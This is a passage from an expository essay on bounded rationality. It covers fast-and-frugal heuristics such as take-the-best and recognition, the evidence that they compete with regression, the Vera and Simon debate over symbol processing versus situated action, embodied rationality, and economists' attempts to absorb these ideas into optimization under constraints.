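Their heuristic, take-the-best, has rules for searching, stopping and deciding. A person who has heard of both cities goes through the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one that distinguishes the cities, and picks the city it favours. For Hamburg and Cologne, the first four cues don't distinguish them. The fifth does, since Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne is not, so the person stops there and correctly answers Hamburg, which has about 1.65 million people to Cologne's 950,000.

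The person never finds out that the next cue favours Cologne. Someone who counted the positive cues, a method called tallying, would find five for each city and have to guess. The heuristic can also give the wrong answer. Essen is larger than Dortmund, but the third cue favours Dortmund because it has a football team in the league and Essen doesn't.

The stopping rule resembles Simon's satisficing, except that the person stops at a good enough reason instead of a good enough option. Whether it is safe to stop depends on the environment. Suppose four cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the first cue favours one city, the other three together cannot outweigh it, because they add up to only 7. Take-the-best then always picks the same city as weighing all the evidence would, with fewer cues to look up. If the weights are 4, 3 and 2, the last two cues can outweigh the first, and a person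 who stops early will sometimes pick the wrong city. Psychologists call the first kind of environment noncompensatory and the second compensatory.

### Recognition and the less-is-more effect

Someone who has heard of only one of two cities can judge which is larger without looking up any cues. The recognition heuristic is to infer that the recognized object has the higher value. *Models of Ecological Rationality* (Goldstein and Gigerenzer, 2002) describes an illustration in which about a dozen Americans and Germans were asked whether San Diego or San Antonio had the larger population. About two-thirds of the Americans correctly answered San Diego. All the Germans did, and about half of them had never heard of San Antonio. San Antonio has since overtaken San Diego, according to the 2010 United States census, so the same inference now gives the wrong answer.

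A larger test gave a less dramatic result. Peter Ayton and Dilek Önkal asked 50 Turkish and 54 British students to forecast 32 English football matches. The Turkish students knew very little about English football but were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the British. When one team was completely unfamiliar to the Turkish students and the other was at least slightly familiar, they picked the more familiar team in 627 of 662 cases.

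The heuristic works where something in the environment connects fame to the hidden quantity. Newspapers, for example, may mention a university more often if it is rich, and people are more likely to know the names that newspapers mention. Goldstein and Gigerenzer measure the result by the recognition validity,

α = R/(R + W),

where R is the number of right answers that recognition would give across all pairs with one recognized object, and W is the number of wrong ones.

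The accuracy to expect follows from counting pairs. Suppose a person recognizes n of N objects. There are n(N − n) pairs in which they recognize one object, (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 in which they recognize neither and n(n − 1)/2 in which they recognize both. They are right with probability α in the first group, and they guess in the second, with probability ½. In the third they use whatever else they know, with probability β, the knowledge validity. Their overall accuracy is therefore

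{ n(N − n)α + ½ × (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 + β × n(n − 1)/2 } ÷ { N(N − 1)/2 }.

With 100 cities, α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, a person who recognizes 50 of the cities faces 2,500 pairs with one familiar city, 1,225 with none and 1,225 with two. They get (2,500 × 0.8 + 1,225 × 0.5 + 1,225 × 0.6)/4,950, or about 67.6 per cent, right. A person who recognizes all 100 can never use recognition and gets 60 per cent right. Someone who recognizes 60 gets the best score, about 68.1 per cent. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call this a less-is-more effect. In the formula, it arises only when recognition is a better guide than further knowledge (α > β).

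Some evidence outside the formula supports the effect. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that American students made slightly more correct inferences about German cities than about American ones, and that German students showed the reverse pattern. But the calculation assumes α stays at 0.8 however many names a person learns, which need not be true. It also doesn't show that the extra information is harmful in itself. Someone who learned the other 50 names but remembered which ones were new could still follow the old rule and score 67.6 per cent. Learning lowers accuracy only because people cannot easily tell afterwards which names they already knew.

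### Contests with regression

Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked colleagues in statistics and economics for methods that might beat take-the-best. One of the rivals was multiple regression, a standard statistical method that finds the cue weights that best fit the data and allows for connections between cues. They then simulated people who varied, from none to all, in how many of the 83 cities they recognized and how many of those cities' cue values they knew. Each simulated person judged all 3,403 pairs of cities.

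Averaged over all states of knowledge, take-the-best and weighted tallying were right 65.8 per cent of the time, regression 65.7 per cent and simple tallying 65.6 per cent. Take-the-best needed an average of 5.9 of the 20 possible pieces of information per pair. When all cue values were known, regression was slightly more accurate than take-the-best, at 69.4 per cent compared with 69.1 per cent.

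Two other rival methods scored only about 62 per cent. They counted a missing feature as evidence against a city, and since most cities lack most of the features, a recognized city often ranked below one that the simulated person had never heard of. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein added the rule of choosing the recognized city, the gap closed. The poor results of these two methods are therefore good evidence for the value of recognition, but not evidence against weighing several cues.

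The contest also tested the methods on the same cities they had learned from. The regression calculated its weights from the true populations, and take-the-best had the true order of the cues. Outside a simulation, people have to apply what they learned from some cases to others. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein therefore ran a second contest in 1999 with 20 data sets on subjects such as dropout rates at Chicago high schools. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half, according to Gigerenzer and Brighton's *Homo Heuristicus* (2009).

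| Method | Average number of cues looked up | Correct on the half used for fitting | Correct on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Although regression fit the known cases best, it was the least accurate at predicting new ones. Experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to predict 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, so even a small lead for take-the-best was a surprise.

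In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues tested take-the-best against stronger methods than regression by entering a neural network and other learning programs in the city contest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these did just as well as take-the-best. Matching such elaborate methods is a good result for a rule a person can carry out in their head, but the tie undermines the claim that ignoring cues is what makes predictions accurate.

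In 2016, Jan Malte Lichtenberg and Özgür Şimşek ran a larger comparison on 60 data sets, testing numerical predictions instead of choices between pairs. Simple models often beat sophisticated ones, especially when there were few cases to learn from. At least one simple model did well on nearly every data set, but no single one did well on all of them. This supports the ecological reading to the extent that success depended on the match between model and data. It also means that a person who had only one heuristic would often have the wrong one.

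The tallying heuristic does well when even the best weighted combination of cues explains half or less of the variation in the outcome, when there are at most ten objects for each cue, and when the cues overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton think such conditions are fairly common in nature.

The heuristics also had help that isn't reflected in their scores, because the researchers had already selected sensible cues and worked out whether each was positively or negatively related to the outcome. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, who showed in the 1970s that equal weights often predict almost as well as the best ones, stressed that choosing the variables takes human judgment. Much of the intelligence in a successful heuristic may lie in the choice of cues.

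### Bias and variance

The usual explanation for these results is that a method can be wrong in more than one way. Imagine that someone applied the same method to many different samples from the same environment. Bias is the distance between the method's average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much its predictions change from sample to sample. If error counts by its square, then

average error = bias² + variance + noise,

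where the noise is the part that nobody could predict.

Suppose the average wait for a certain bus is 10 minutes, and single waits have a variance of 36. A passenger who estimates the average from four waits has no bias, but the estimate has a variance of 36/4 = 9. Another passenger ignores the data and always says 8 minutes. This estimate has no variance and a squared bias of 2² = 4, so its expected squared error is 4, compared with 9 for the first passenger. With nine waits to average, the two do equally well, and with 36 the first passenger's error falls to 1. Regression is like the first passenger because it has to estimate a weight for every cue, and the estimates shift with each new sample, while take-the-best has to learn only the order of the cues.

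The second passenger did well because 8 happens to be close to 10. If the true average were 14 minutes, the error would be 36. A bias therefore helps only in environments that suit it, as the ecological reading holds.

The example also shows that the argument does not require discarding information. A passenger who took the midpoint between 8 and the average of the four waits would have a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2.25, for a total of 3.25, which is lower than either of the other totals. The Encyclopedia points out that Bayesian statisticians deliberately introduce this kind of bias through their prior beliefs. Bias can reduce error, but the best amount may be less than a simple heuristic has.

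A further difficulty is that the textbook sum holds for squared error, whereas a choice between two cities is either right or wrong. For such choices, reducing variance can make a method less accurate. If a method picks the larger city in 70 per cent of samples, its typical answer is right, and making it steadier would remove the mistakes it makes in the other 30 per cent. But if it picks the larger city in only 30 per cent of samples, its typical answer is wrong, and making it steadier would remove its few correct answers. Pedro Domingos found a more general formula in 2000 that covers such cases, but the effect of variance in it depends on the measure of error. The contest scores are unaffected because they count right answers directly, but the textbook formula cannot by itself explain them.

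### Whether people use these heuristics

A heuristic could outperform every rival strategy even if nobody used it. In their simulations, Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed, without testing, that people use take-the-best. They did report that the recognition heuristic had predicted between 90 and 100 per cent of individual choices, even when participants had learned facts that suggested the opposite answer.

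High agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person who weighed everything they knew would also usually choose the familiar city. In *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)* (2003), Daniel Oppenheimer separated the two explanations by pairing invented foreign cities with real places that his participants knew to be small, or knew for some reason other than size, such as Chernobyl. Participants more often chose the invented city. Recognition evidently influences people's choices, but they do not follow it blindly when they know why they recognize a name.

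The results for take-the-best are also mixed. Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks tested its three rules separately in *Empirical tests of a fast-and-frugal heuristic*, also from 2003. Their participants could buy information about pairs of companies before choosing which share would do better. Only about a third followed all three rules. Many others kept buying information after finding a cue that distinguished the companies, although this cost them money.

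Gigerenzer and Goldstein could object that they had proposed take-the-best for facts that people recall from memory, not facts they see on a screen. Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer tested this by having people memorize details about suspects in an imaginary crime. People relied on take-the-best more often when they had to recall the details than when they could see them, and more often when they had learned them as words than as pictures. This fits the conventional explanation that the heuristic saves effort, which Gigerenzer and Brighton consider incomplete.

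The ecological reading also predicts that people will change their procedure when the environment changes. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto tested this in *SSL* in 2006. Participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy and learned after each answer whether they were right. Some worked in an environment where take-the-best gave the most correct answers, and others in one where weighing all the cues did. With enough practice, the procedure that performed best in each environment also best described what people did. Rieskamp and Otto attribute this to reinforcement, in which people try out procedures and use the successful ones more often.

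In the same year, Bröder and Schiffer published a less favourable result in *Adaptive Flexibility and Maladaptive Routines in Selecting Fast and Frugal Decision Strategies*. In two experiments with a simulated stock market, 241 people mostly found a suitable procedure for the environment they started in. When the researchers later changed the pay-offs so that a different procedure was better, many kept using the old one. People can fit a heuristic to a new environment, but once they have a routine they are slow to notice that it no longer fits.

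### Which environment, and who describes it

Any procedure succeeds in some environment. A person who always picked the city that comes first in the alphabet as the larger would do well in a country whose large cities happened to have names beginning with A and B. If a theorist may look for a suitable environment after seeing which procedure people use, the claim that the procedure fits the environment is empty. The same problem arises when an economist chooses a search cost, or a resource-rational theorist chooses a thinking time, that makes the observed behaviour optimal.

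Theorists disagree about where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. *Lifeworld Analysis* argues that Newell and Simon blurred it by using "task environment" for the formal structure of choices and outcomes in a problem. If the environment is the problem as the agent sees it, a person who misunderstands the problem still fits their environment perfectly. The Encyclopedia describes a similar disagreement about the limits of memory. Lewis and colleagues count these limits as part of the environment, while John Anderson and Lael Schooler treat them as features of the organism that have adapted to the environment.

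Even with a clear boundary, the result depends on which cases the environment includes. The ten largest cities in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's data form 45 pairs. In 21 of these, only one city has a football team in the top league, and that city is the larger one in just ten. The football cue has a validity of 87 per cent in the full list, but it is no better than chance among the cities people are most likely to talk about. Take-the-best as a whole, with the original order of cues, still gets 80 per cent of the 45 pairs right, because earlier cues correctly decide nine of the eleven pairs that the football cue would get wrong.

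Researchers can avoid the circularity by naming the cases, the cues and the measure of success before they run the test. The second contest comes close to this, since ten of its 20 data sets came from a regression textbook that was not compiled to favor simple heuristics. The conditions for tallying also help, because anyone can check the number of objects per cue without knowing which method will win. Such tests cannot establish that the chosen data sets resemble the environments in which people live or in which their minds evolved. Brunswik's demand for typical situations applies here too, and a collection of convenient data sets does not meet it.

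### How a person finds the right heuristic

Take-the-best is quick to use, but a person must first know which cues are more valid and have them in order. The Encyclopedia objects that the usual count of cues looked up leaves out this work and the work of finding out whether the environment is noncompensatory. Chater and colleagues argue that if the brain can consider many cues in parallel, looking at them one by one saves no time.

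The order may matter less than this objection assumes. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also tested the Minimalist, a version in which people look up cues in random order and need to know only which way each one points. It was right 64.7 per cent of the time on average, against 65.8 per cent for take-the-best. The gap grew to about 4 percentage points with complete knowledge of all the cities. A person with a rough idea of the order should score somewhere in between.

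Choosing between heuristics is harder. Sometimes the situation settles the choice, since nobody can use the recognition heuristic when both names are familiar. In other cases evolution may have settled it. Wild Norway rats prefer food they have smelled on another rat's breath to food that is new to them, even if the other rat is ill. Evolution can select such a rule over many generations without any rat having to compare it with other rules.

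Rieskamp and Otto's reinforcement learning is a plausible mechanism for heuristics that people choose during their own lives, but it needs feedback, and much more of it when the rival procedures are similarly accurate. In the second contest, take-the-best was right on 71 per cent of new cases and regression on 68 per cent. If a person used each procedure on separate problems and counted the results, they would need nearly 1,300 judgments with each before the better one had a 95 per cent chance of being ahead. Few people receive that much clear feedback about anything. Experience can teach them to drop a procedure that is much worse than another, as in experiments where the environment clearly favours one, but it can hardly have taught them to prefer take-the-best to regression when the difference is three percentage points.

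## Symbol processing or situated action: which theory of mind bounded rationality needs

Take-the-best can be written as a computer program, and Simon believed that human thinking consists of programs of this kind. In 1993 he defended that belief against researchers who thought it misdescribed how people act. The dispute matters for procedural rationality because judging a process of choice requires some idea of what that process is.

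### The physical symbol system hypothesis

*Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993) defines a symbol as a pattern that stands for something. A physical symbol system has a memory for symbols and structures built from them. It turns what it senses into symbols, changes stored symbols, and turns some of them into movement. It must also be able to compare two patterns and behave differently depending on whether they match. When a person sees a cat, for example, a symbol for the cat gives access to what they remember about cats, and another symbol may set off the movement of petting it. The symbols need not be words, the person need not be aware of them, and they can misrepresent what is there.

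In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. If it is sufficient, a machine could be intelligent by processing symbols alone, and one generally intelligent program would establish this. If it is also necessary, everything intelligent is a symbol system, including people. A single intelligent creature that worked in some other way would refute that second claim.

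Petracca argues that Simon never separated this theory of mind from bounded rationality. In 1990 Simon extended the image of the scissors to "all physical symbol systems", with the structure of the task as one blade and the actor's computational capabilities as the other. In the 1993 paper, Vera and Simon wrote that "bounded rationality is the name of the game" in both chess and what people call the real world. They argued that rationality is bounded because the world changes continually and is far too complex for anyone to represent in full, so both quick reactions and plans have to work with drastically simplified versions of it.

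### Objections to plans and problem spaces

The advocates of situated action were a loose group. One of them, Suchman (1985), rejected the view that actions derive from plans, which can prescribe them at any level of detail, in *Plans and Situated Actions*. She studied how people use machines and worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In one of her examples, a canoeist plans a course through some rapids. Once in the water, she argued, the canoeist in effect abandons the plan and relies on skill.

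Vera and Simon thought this would surprise experienced canoeists. A good plan includes a rough path and rules for getting back to it after dodging a rock, and it keeps the canoe out of places where only quick reactions could save it. A chess master likewise looks many moves ahead but uses the analysis only to choose the next move, then thinks again after the opponent replies.

Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores criticized bounded rationality directly. They granted that Simon's decision maker cannot evaluate every alternative, but objected that the theory assumes a well-defined space of alternatives, which the observer imposes on a manager's untidy situation. Vera and Simon called this a misrepresentation, because symbolic programs can revise their description of a problem as they work on it. Simon's 1955 paper partly supports both sides. Its formal model starts from a given set of options,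 but Simon also reported that the people he asked about a hot-dog stand tried to invent new ones.

### Two ways to solve the Tower of Hanoi

Vera and Simon used a puzzle to show that a symbol system can work without plans and inner models. Three disks, numbered 1 to 3 from smallest to largest, are stacked on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to peg C, using peg B as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may not put a disk on top of a smaller one.

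The goal-recursive strategy breaks the problem into moving smaller towers. To get three disks to C, it moves the top two to B, then disk 3 to C, then the other two to C. It moves each pair in the same way, with one disk fewer. The seven moves are 1 to C, 2 to B, 1 to B, 3 to C, 1 to A, 2 to C, 1 to C. A program can generate them without checking the pegs, provided it stores the goals it has still to achieve.

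Under the perceptual strategy, the program finds the largest disk that is not yet on C and moves it there if nothing is in the way. Otherwise it finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one to the remaining peg, and so on until it reaches a disk it can move. After every move it looks at the puzzle again and repeats the procedure. At the start, disk 3 should go to C, but disk 2 is in the way. Disk 2 should go to B, but disk 1 is in the way, so disk 1 goes to C. Continuing this way produces the same seven moves.

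The strategies produce different moves when someone interferes. After three moves, disks 1 and 2 are on B and disk 3 is alone on A. Suppose a bystander puts disk 1 back on A. The goal-recursive program doesn't check where the disks are, so its next move is still disk 3 to C, which is now illegal because disk 1 is on top of disk 3. The perceptual program detects that disk 1 is in the way, returns it to B and continues.

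With the perceptual strategy, the player sets twelve goals over the seven moves but holds only one in memory at a time. With the recursive strategy, the player sets only seven but has to hold up to three at once, and with ten disks would have to hold ten. The perceptual strategy is therefore better for a player with a poor memory, and the recursive strategy for one who can't see the pegs well.

Vera and Simon concluded that the perceptual program meets every condition for situated action. It has no plan and no inner copy of the puzzle, and it can handle unexpected events. But it is also a symbolic program, because its rules refer to things like "the largest disk not yet on the goal peg". If they are right, situated action is one of the things a symbol system can do.

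People use both strategies, and many also discover a rhythm in which the smallest disk moves every second turn, the next disk on half of the remaining turns, and so on, which works only if nobody interrupts. Beginners often follow some form of the perceptual strategy and move towards the recursive one as they improve, so in this puzzle practice brings more planning. This is awkward for writers on situated action, who tend to describe beginners as thinking about the equipment and experts as simply acting.

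People's errors can reveal which strategy they used, even when the finished task does not. Jill Larkin, who wrote a program that makes coffee and solves equations in the perceptual way, also recorded 100 errors people made while preparing coffee. Seventy happened because the equipment concealed something the person needed to know, such as whether the pot was already full. Someone relying on a remembered list of steps should err more often by losing their place.

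### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built robots that wandered around offices without a map. Their control system had layers that worked largely independently. In the lowest layer, sonar sensors measured the distance to nearby objects every second. One component stopped the robot if something was straight ahead. Another treated each object as if it pushed the robot away, added up the pushes and turned the robot in the resulting direction. Higher layers made the robot wander and explore, and could override the lower ones. One of Brooks's robots, named Herbert, collected empty soda cans.

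Brooks took the robots as evidence that intelligent behaviour does not require a central model of the world. Vera and Simon replied that they were "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". This is correct by their definition, because the sonar produces numbers, the program compares them with a threshold, and the result controls the wheels.

But the definition then covers a great deal. Clancey (1993), in a reply also titled *Situated Action*, objected that it puts vending machines, cats and people in one class. Vera and Simon also counted the information in DNA as symbolic, and saw every reason to count the nerve impulses in an inborn reflex. In a footnote they said, without arguing for it, that they believed the neural network steering a robot van called Navlab was symbolic too. Widening the definition makes the claim that intelligence requires symbols safer, but we then learn less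 about a mind from hearing that it is a symbol system.

They also doubted that Brooks's layers of reactions would extend to harder tasks, an objection that is easier to test. Navlab's builders had earlier made indoor robots much like his, and these failed badly outdoors. Navlab's network could follow a road but could not decide to turn left to reach a destination, so another part of the system planned the route on a map. Chimpanzees seem to need something like a map too. A chimpanzee carried to hidden food in a familiar area later returns by the most direct route, whatever path it was carried along. These cases are good evidence that some tasks require an inner map, but they don't show whether other tasks involve symbols at all.

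### Four replies

The journal *Cognitive Science* printed four replies in the same issue. According to Petracca, Suchman replied that Vera and Simon still treated plans and situated action as separate, with situated action taking over when a plan breaks down. In her view, making and using a plan is itself situated action. Vera and Simon's account of flexible plans answers her canoe example, since a plan with rules for recovery still shapes what the canoeist does in the rapids. It doesn't answer her reply, but they would no longer disagree with any prediction about canoeists that follows from it.

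James Greeno and Joyce Moore treated symbol processing as one kind of situated activity, rather than the reverse, as Vera and Simon had. They pointed to what the psychologist James Gibson called affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer. On their account, a person can grasp a cup by its handle without first forming a symbol for the handle. The question was therefore whether symbols are necessary, and the Tower of Hanoi comparison shows only that they are sufficient.

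Vera and Simon had argued that affordances depend on elaborate processing. No "curving road" exists on a driver's retina, and engineers had found it very hard to make a machine detect one. This shows that the brain does a lot of work to see a bend as something to steer round. Whether that work counts as symbolic again depends on the broad definition of a symbol, so Greeno and Moore's question remains unanswered.

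Philip Agre and David Chapman had written Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice. Pengi has a marker for "the bee that is chasing me", whichever bee that is, but no names for individual bees. Agre and Chapman denied that this marker was a symbol in the traditional sense. Vera and Simon were clearly right to answer that the words "this" and "she" also refer to different things on different occasions, and nobody doubts that they are symbols.

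In his reply, Agre argued more generally that cognitivists think in terms of a mental inside and a worldly outside, with a copy of the world in the head, and have no stable place for things that exist only between agent and world, such as being chased. He had been working towards this view for some years. Agre (1988), in *Writing and Representation*, criticized the idea that a representation has the same content whoever holds it and whatever they are doing. His own model of a representation was a set of written instructions on a sheet of paper in someone's hand. Vera and Simon could accept that which bee the marker picks out depends on where the penguin is. They would then still disagree with Agre about where to divide agent from world.

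Clancey's argument is the hardest to answer. A person who reads a map sees the marks, interprets them and may later interpret them differently. A neuroscientist may find patterns in the person's brain that correspond to streets and call them symbols, but they are symbols only to the neuroscientist, because the person does not read them. Clancey accused Vera and Simon of confusing such patterns with symbols that a person reads when they described memory as "an indexed encyclopedia". He also rejected their use of the Tower of Hanoi. He argued that people who solve the puzzle are situated whichever strategy they follow, because "situated" describes how a brain works, with perceiving and moving shaping each other from moment to moment. A program that makes the same moves therefore can't show how a brain produces them.

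Vera and Simon had stressed that symbols need not be conscious, but Clancey's complaint is about who interprets them, and their case does not answer it. His alternative, however, was a sketch that he called highly simplified and based largely on Gerald Edelman's theory of the brain. He also accepted that people need symbolic reasoning to guide their reactions and that symbolic models describe much behaviour well. The philosopher Peter Slezak, in *Situated cognition*, likewise judged that Vera and Simon had rebutted many of the claims against them but overlooked one important reading.

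### Did the exchange fix the meaning of bounded rationality?

Petracca argues in *Bounded Rationality Meets Situated and Embodied Cognition* that the exchange also mattered for economics. Simon founded bounded rationality and helped found cognitivism, so his rejection of situated action in effect became the authorized interpretation of his own idea. Psychologists moved on to situated theories and later to embodied ones, in which the body takes part in thinking, but researchers studying rationality did not. Petracca calls this a "road not taken". He argues that Kahneman and Tversky's followers and Gigerenzer's, despite their disagreements, both regard thinking as the processing of symbols that represent the world well or badly.

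His evidence is the resemblance between their work and Simon's. In Kahneman and Tversky's programme, biases belong to the mind alone, like bugs in software. Gigerenzer's group specify each heuristic precisely enough to run it on a computer, and say that they follow Newell and Simon in this. Mastrogiorgio and Petracca (2016), in *Embodying rationality*, add that ecological theorists describe environments by formal features, such as how redundant the available information is. A playground and a battlefield could then have the same description, although they mean very different things to the people in them.

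The resemblance is real, but the role of the 1993 exchange is doubtful. Kahneman and Tversky began their programme in the 1970s, and Petracca himself finds the cognitivist framework stated plainly in Newell and Simon's 1972 book, so the exchange cannot have brought the computer metaphor into either programme. At most it discouraged people from giving the metaphor up, and showing even that would require finding researchers on rationality who read the exchange and concluded from it that they should keep the metaphor.

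Clancey's distinction between a model and a mechanism weakens the charge further. Someone can write take-the-best as a program to test it on 83 cities without believing that the brain stores such a program. In *Embodying Bounded Rationality* (2021), Petracca is more cautious about ecological rationality than he was in 2015. He notes that ecological rationality relies less on mental representations than Simon did, because a simple rule that exploits the environment needs less of an inner model.

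Petracca wrote in 2015 that Simon wanted bounded rationality understood in a "non-situated and disembodied manner". This is hard to reconcile with Miłkowski's view of Simon, in which physical symbol systems have to be both situated and adaptive, since otherwise they could not be flexible enough to support thought. The 1993 paper supports Miłkowski, because it includes senses and movement in the definition of a symbol system and warns that a planner with a simplified model of the world will not survive long unless it can also react when the model is wrong.

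Much of the conflict comes from different meanings of "situated". Simon's systems are situated in that they respond to and depend on their surroundings. Clancey used the word to mean that perceiving and acting shape each other with no symbols in between, which Simon never accepted. Miłkowski concedes that Simon's treatment of symbols remained vague, which is why it could so easily cover Brooks's robots.

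Simon's foraging creature of 1956 suggests that bounded rationality can do without the symbol-processing hypothesis. The creature has no map, plan or list of options, and Brooks could have built a robot like it. Someone who thinks its behaviour involves no symbols can still accept everything Simon proved about its chances of survival. A theory of mind matters more when the agent has several possible procedures, as in the Tower of Hanoi, and the theorist must know whether remembering a goal is harder for the agent than looking at a peg.

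### Where the agent ends

Agre's complaint about inside and outside fits Simon imperfectly, because Simon kept changing where he drew the line between them. In 1955 he put part of the environment within the organism's skin, and when he wrote about the ant he put memory in the environment too. These statements are difficult to reconcile with his 1993 claim, made with Vera, that affordances are "in the head, not in the external environment". For example, a driver who has learned to see a bend as something to steer round keeps that knowledge in memory. Simon's account of the ant would place it in the environment, but the 1993 claim would place it in the head.

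Where we draw the line between agent and environment affects what counts as a limit on the agent. A player who can hold only two goals in mind cannot carry out the recursive strategy for three disks, but can use the perceptual one, because they can see their progress on the pegs. If the agent is the player alone, its memory is too small for the recursive method, but if the agent includes the pegs, it has all the memory the task requires. A resource-rational theorist faces the same choice, since the best procedure for a person with a pencil may be impossible for the person alone.

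The philosopher Andy Clark, whose comments on Simon appear in *Embodying Bounded Rationality*, credits him with seeing that things outside the body can work as a kind of memory. Clark would have enlarged the self to include them, but Simon "chose to go the other way" and defined the self so narrowly that it excluded even biological memory. Both treat a notebook and a memorized list alike, but on Clark's view someone who buys a notebook becomes a more capable thinker, while on Simon's the same simple thinker now has a better environment.

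An ant measures a crack in a rock that might serve as a nest by running around inside for a fixed time, laying a trail of scent, and leaving. Later it returns, takes a different irregular path and registers how often it crosses the old trail. For random paths of given lengths, the expected number of crossings is inversely proportional to the area of the floor, so half as many crossings indicate a nest twice as large. The ant needs no mental picture of its first path because the scent is still on the floor. Philosophers disagree about whether this is reasoning, and the answer partly depends on whether the scent counts as part of the ant's memory.

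### Embodied and enactive rationality

Several researchers have tried to rebuild bounded rationality on the theories Simon rejected. *Embodying Bounded Rationality* orders these proposals by how far they depart from his view.

| Version | Inner representations | Standard of rationality | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied bounded rationality | Kept, but made from the brain's systems for sensing and moving | Fit with the environment | Understanding another person's reach by partly simulating one's own |
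| Body rationality | Needed less | Fit with the environment | Using a thumb as a ruler |
| Extended rationality | Kept, with part of the work done outside the body | Fit with an environment that people themselves build | Using a notebook as memory |
| Embodied rationality | Rejected | Unsettled | A hand that shapes itself to the object it is about to grasp |

The neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese and the philosopher Riccardo Viale use the label for the first version. In 1998 Gallese and Alvin Goldman suggested that mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing, support a "simulation heuristic" for reading minds. Reusing one's own motor system would be quicker and take less effort than working out another person's intentions from a theory. This view is close to Simon's but differs on what the representations are made of.

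The newest prediction is that the shape of a person's body affects their judgment. On the older readings, choice depends on what a person knows, what they can compute and what surrounds them. Dennis Proffitt and Sally Linkenauger argue that people see distances in proportion to their bodies. Someone about to grasp an object judges how far away it is by the length of their reach or the size of their hand. Two people with the same knowledge and the same ability to compute could then see the same shelf differently. Simon could treat the greater reach of a long arm as one more constraint, as he treated top speed, but he has no similar reason to expect a long arm to make the shelf look nearer.

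Other examples separate the theories less well. People catch a ball by fixing their gaze on it and adjusting their running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant, so they don't need to calculate its path. But Gigerenzer had already described this as an ecological heuristic. *Embodying Bounded Rationality* also traces the round numbers that people favour in estimates, such as 10, 20 and 50, to counting on ten fingers. This may be right about the origin of those numbers, but having ten fingers doesn't determine which base people use, since the Babylonians built their arithmetic on 60.

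The philosopher Shaun Gallagher, the main advocate of the most radical version, holds the enactive view that thinking is skilled interaction with the world and needs no inner model of it. He describes a patient who could not recognize objects by sight. The patient called a picture of a clarinet a pencil while his fingers began to play an imaginary clarinet. Gallagher takes this to show that the hand can have a rationality of its own. The case suggests that the brain can prepare a suitable movement without a correct conscious judgment. But Vera and Simon would have expected that, because in their theory most symbols never reach consciousness.

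Petracca thinks the two moderate versions are better supported so far, because the theories of perception and movement behind them have had more empirical success. This evidence is indirect, since a theory can correctly describe how people see the products on a shelf but explain little about how well they choose among them. He thinks the radical versions may do better with institutions such as markets, where what counts as a sensible action emerges from many people dealing with one another.

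A more basic difficulty, which Petracca acknowledges, is that radical embodied rationality has no existing standard of rationality to build on. Some of its supporters reject success in adapting to an environment as the standard. Those who draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view, add that nobody can assess a situation entirely from the outside. Simon could say that his forager had failed if it starved, and an enactive theorist who calls a hand's grip rational needs a comparable way to tell when a grip is not rational.

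## Whether optimization under constraints can absorb the other readings

Unlike the enactive theorists, economists have a settled standard of rationality, which is choosing the best available option. Many think they can extend it to limited agents by adding the costs and limits of information and thought. If they are right, optimization under constraints already includes whatever is sound in the other readings, which differ only in the constraint they stress. Gigerenzer (2024), in *From bounded rationality to ecological rationality*, complains that economists "hijacked" Simon's idea in this way.

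### The hallway syllogism

Jonathan Bendor, a political economist at Stanford, set out the economists' view as an argument in order to reject it. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, repeats it under the name "hallway syllogism":

1. Bounded rationality comes down to satisficing.
2. Satisficing is simply a theory of search that takes the costs of computation into account.
3. Therefore, bounded rationality is a minor amendment to optimal search theory.

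The first premise is wrong because satisficing is only one part of bounded rationality. It is a theory of search, and, as Bendor writes in *Bounded Rationality and Politics*, "It is not the Behavioral Theory of Everything." Someone who uses take-the-best to compare two cities already has both options and has no aspiration level to meet. Other theories use aspiration levels, but not to decide when to stop searching. In theories of reinforcement learning, people repeat actions that succeed, so the theorist has to define success. If a game can award 0, 1, 3 or 5 points, a player who receives 3 will repeat the move only if 3 is good enough. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which Bendor regards as a kind of aspiration level.

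The second premise is more plausible, because the reservation-price rule, like satisficing, tells a searcher to take the first option above a certain level. Optimal searchers usually stop before examining every option, so Bendor criticizes colleagues who think satisficing easily defeats optimal search theory just because real people stop early. The levels can still differ, because optimal search theory requires one that balances the cost of searching against the gain, whereas a satisficer's may come from habit or past experience. Bendor adds that researchers tend to assume a satisficer's level is too low, although a level that nobody has calculated can just as easily be too high.

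The premise also conflates the cost of searching with the effort of computation. In McCall's model, an unemployed worker pays for each job offer but calculates the lowest wage worth accepting without effort. Ordinary search theory therefore leaves out the computational effort that the premise mentions.

Adding those costs can be more than a minor amendment, as Bendor shows by comparing chess with tic-tac-toe. In both games the players see everything, the game must end, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so classical game theory treats them alike. Players can fill the nine squares of tic-tac-toe in at most 362,880 orders, and most adults find the game pointless because they know how to avoid losing. Theories with and without cognitive limits make the same predictions about it. In chess their predictions differ, and knowing whether a player is a novice or an expert helps predict the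 moves. Limits on thought matter only when a task exceeds them, so the size of the amendment depends on the task.

### The regress of deliberation

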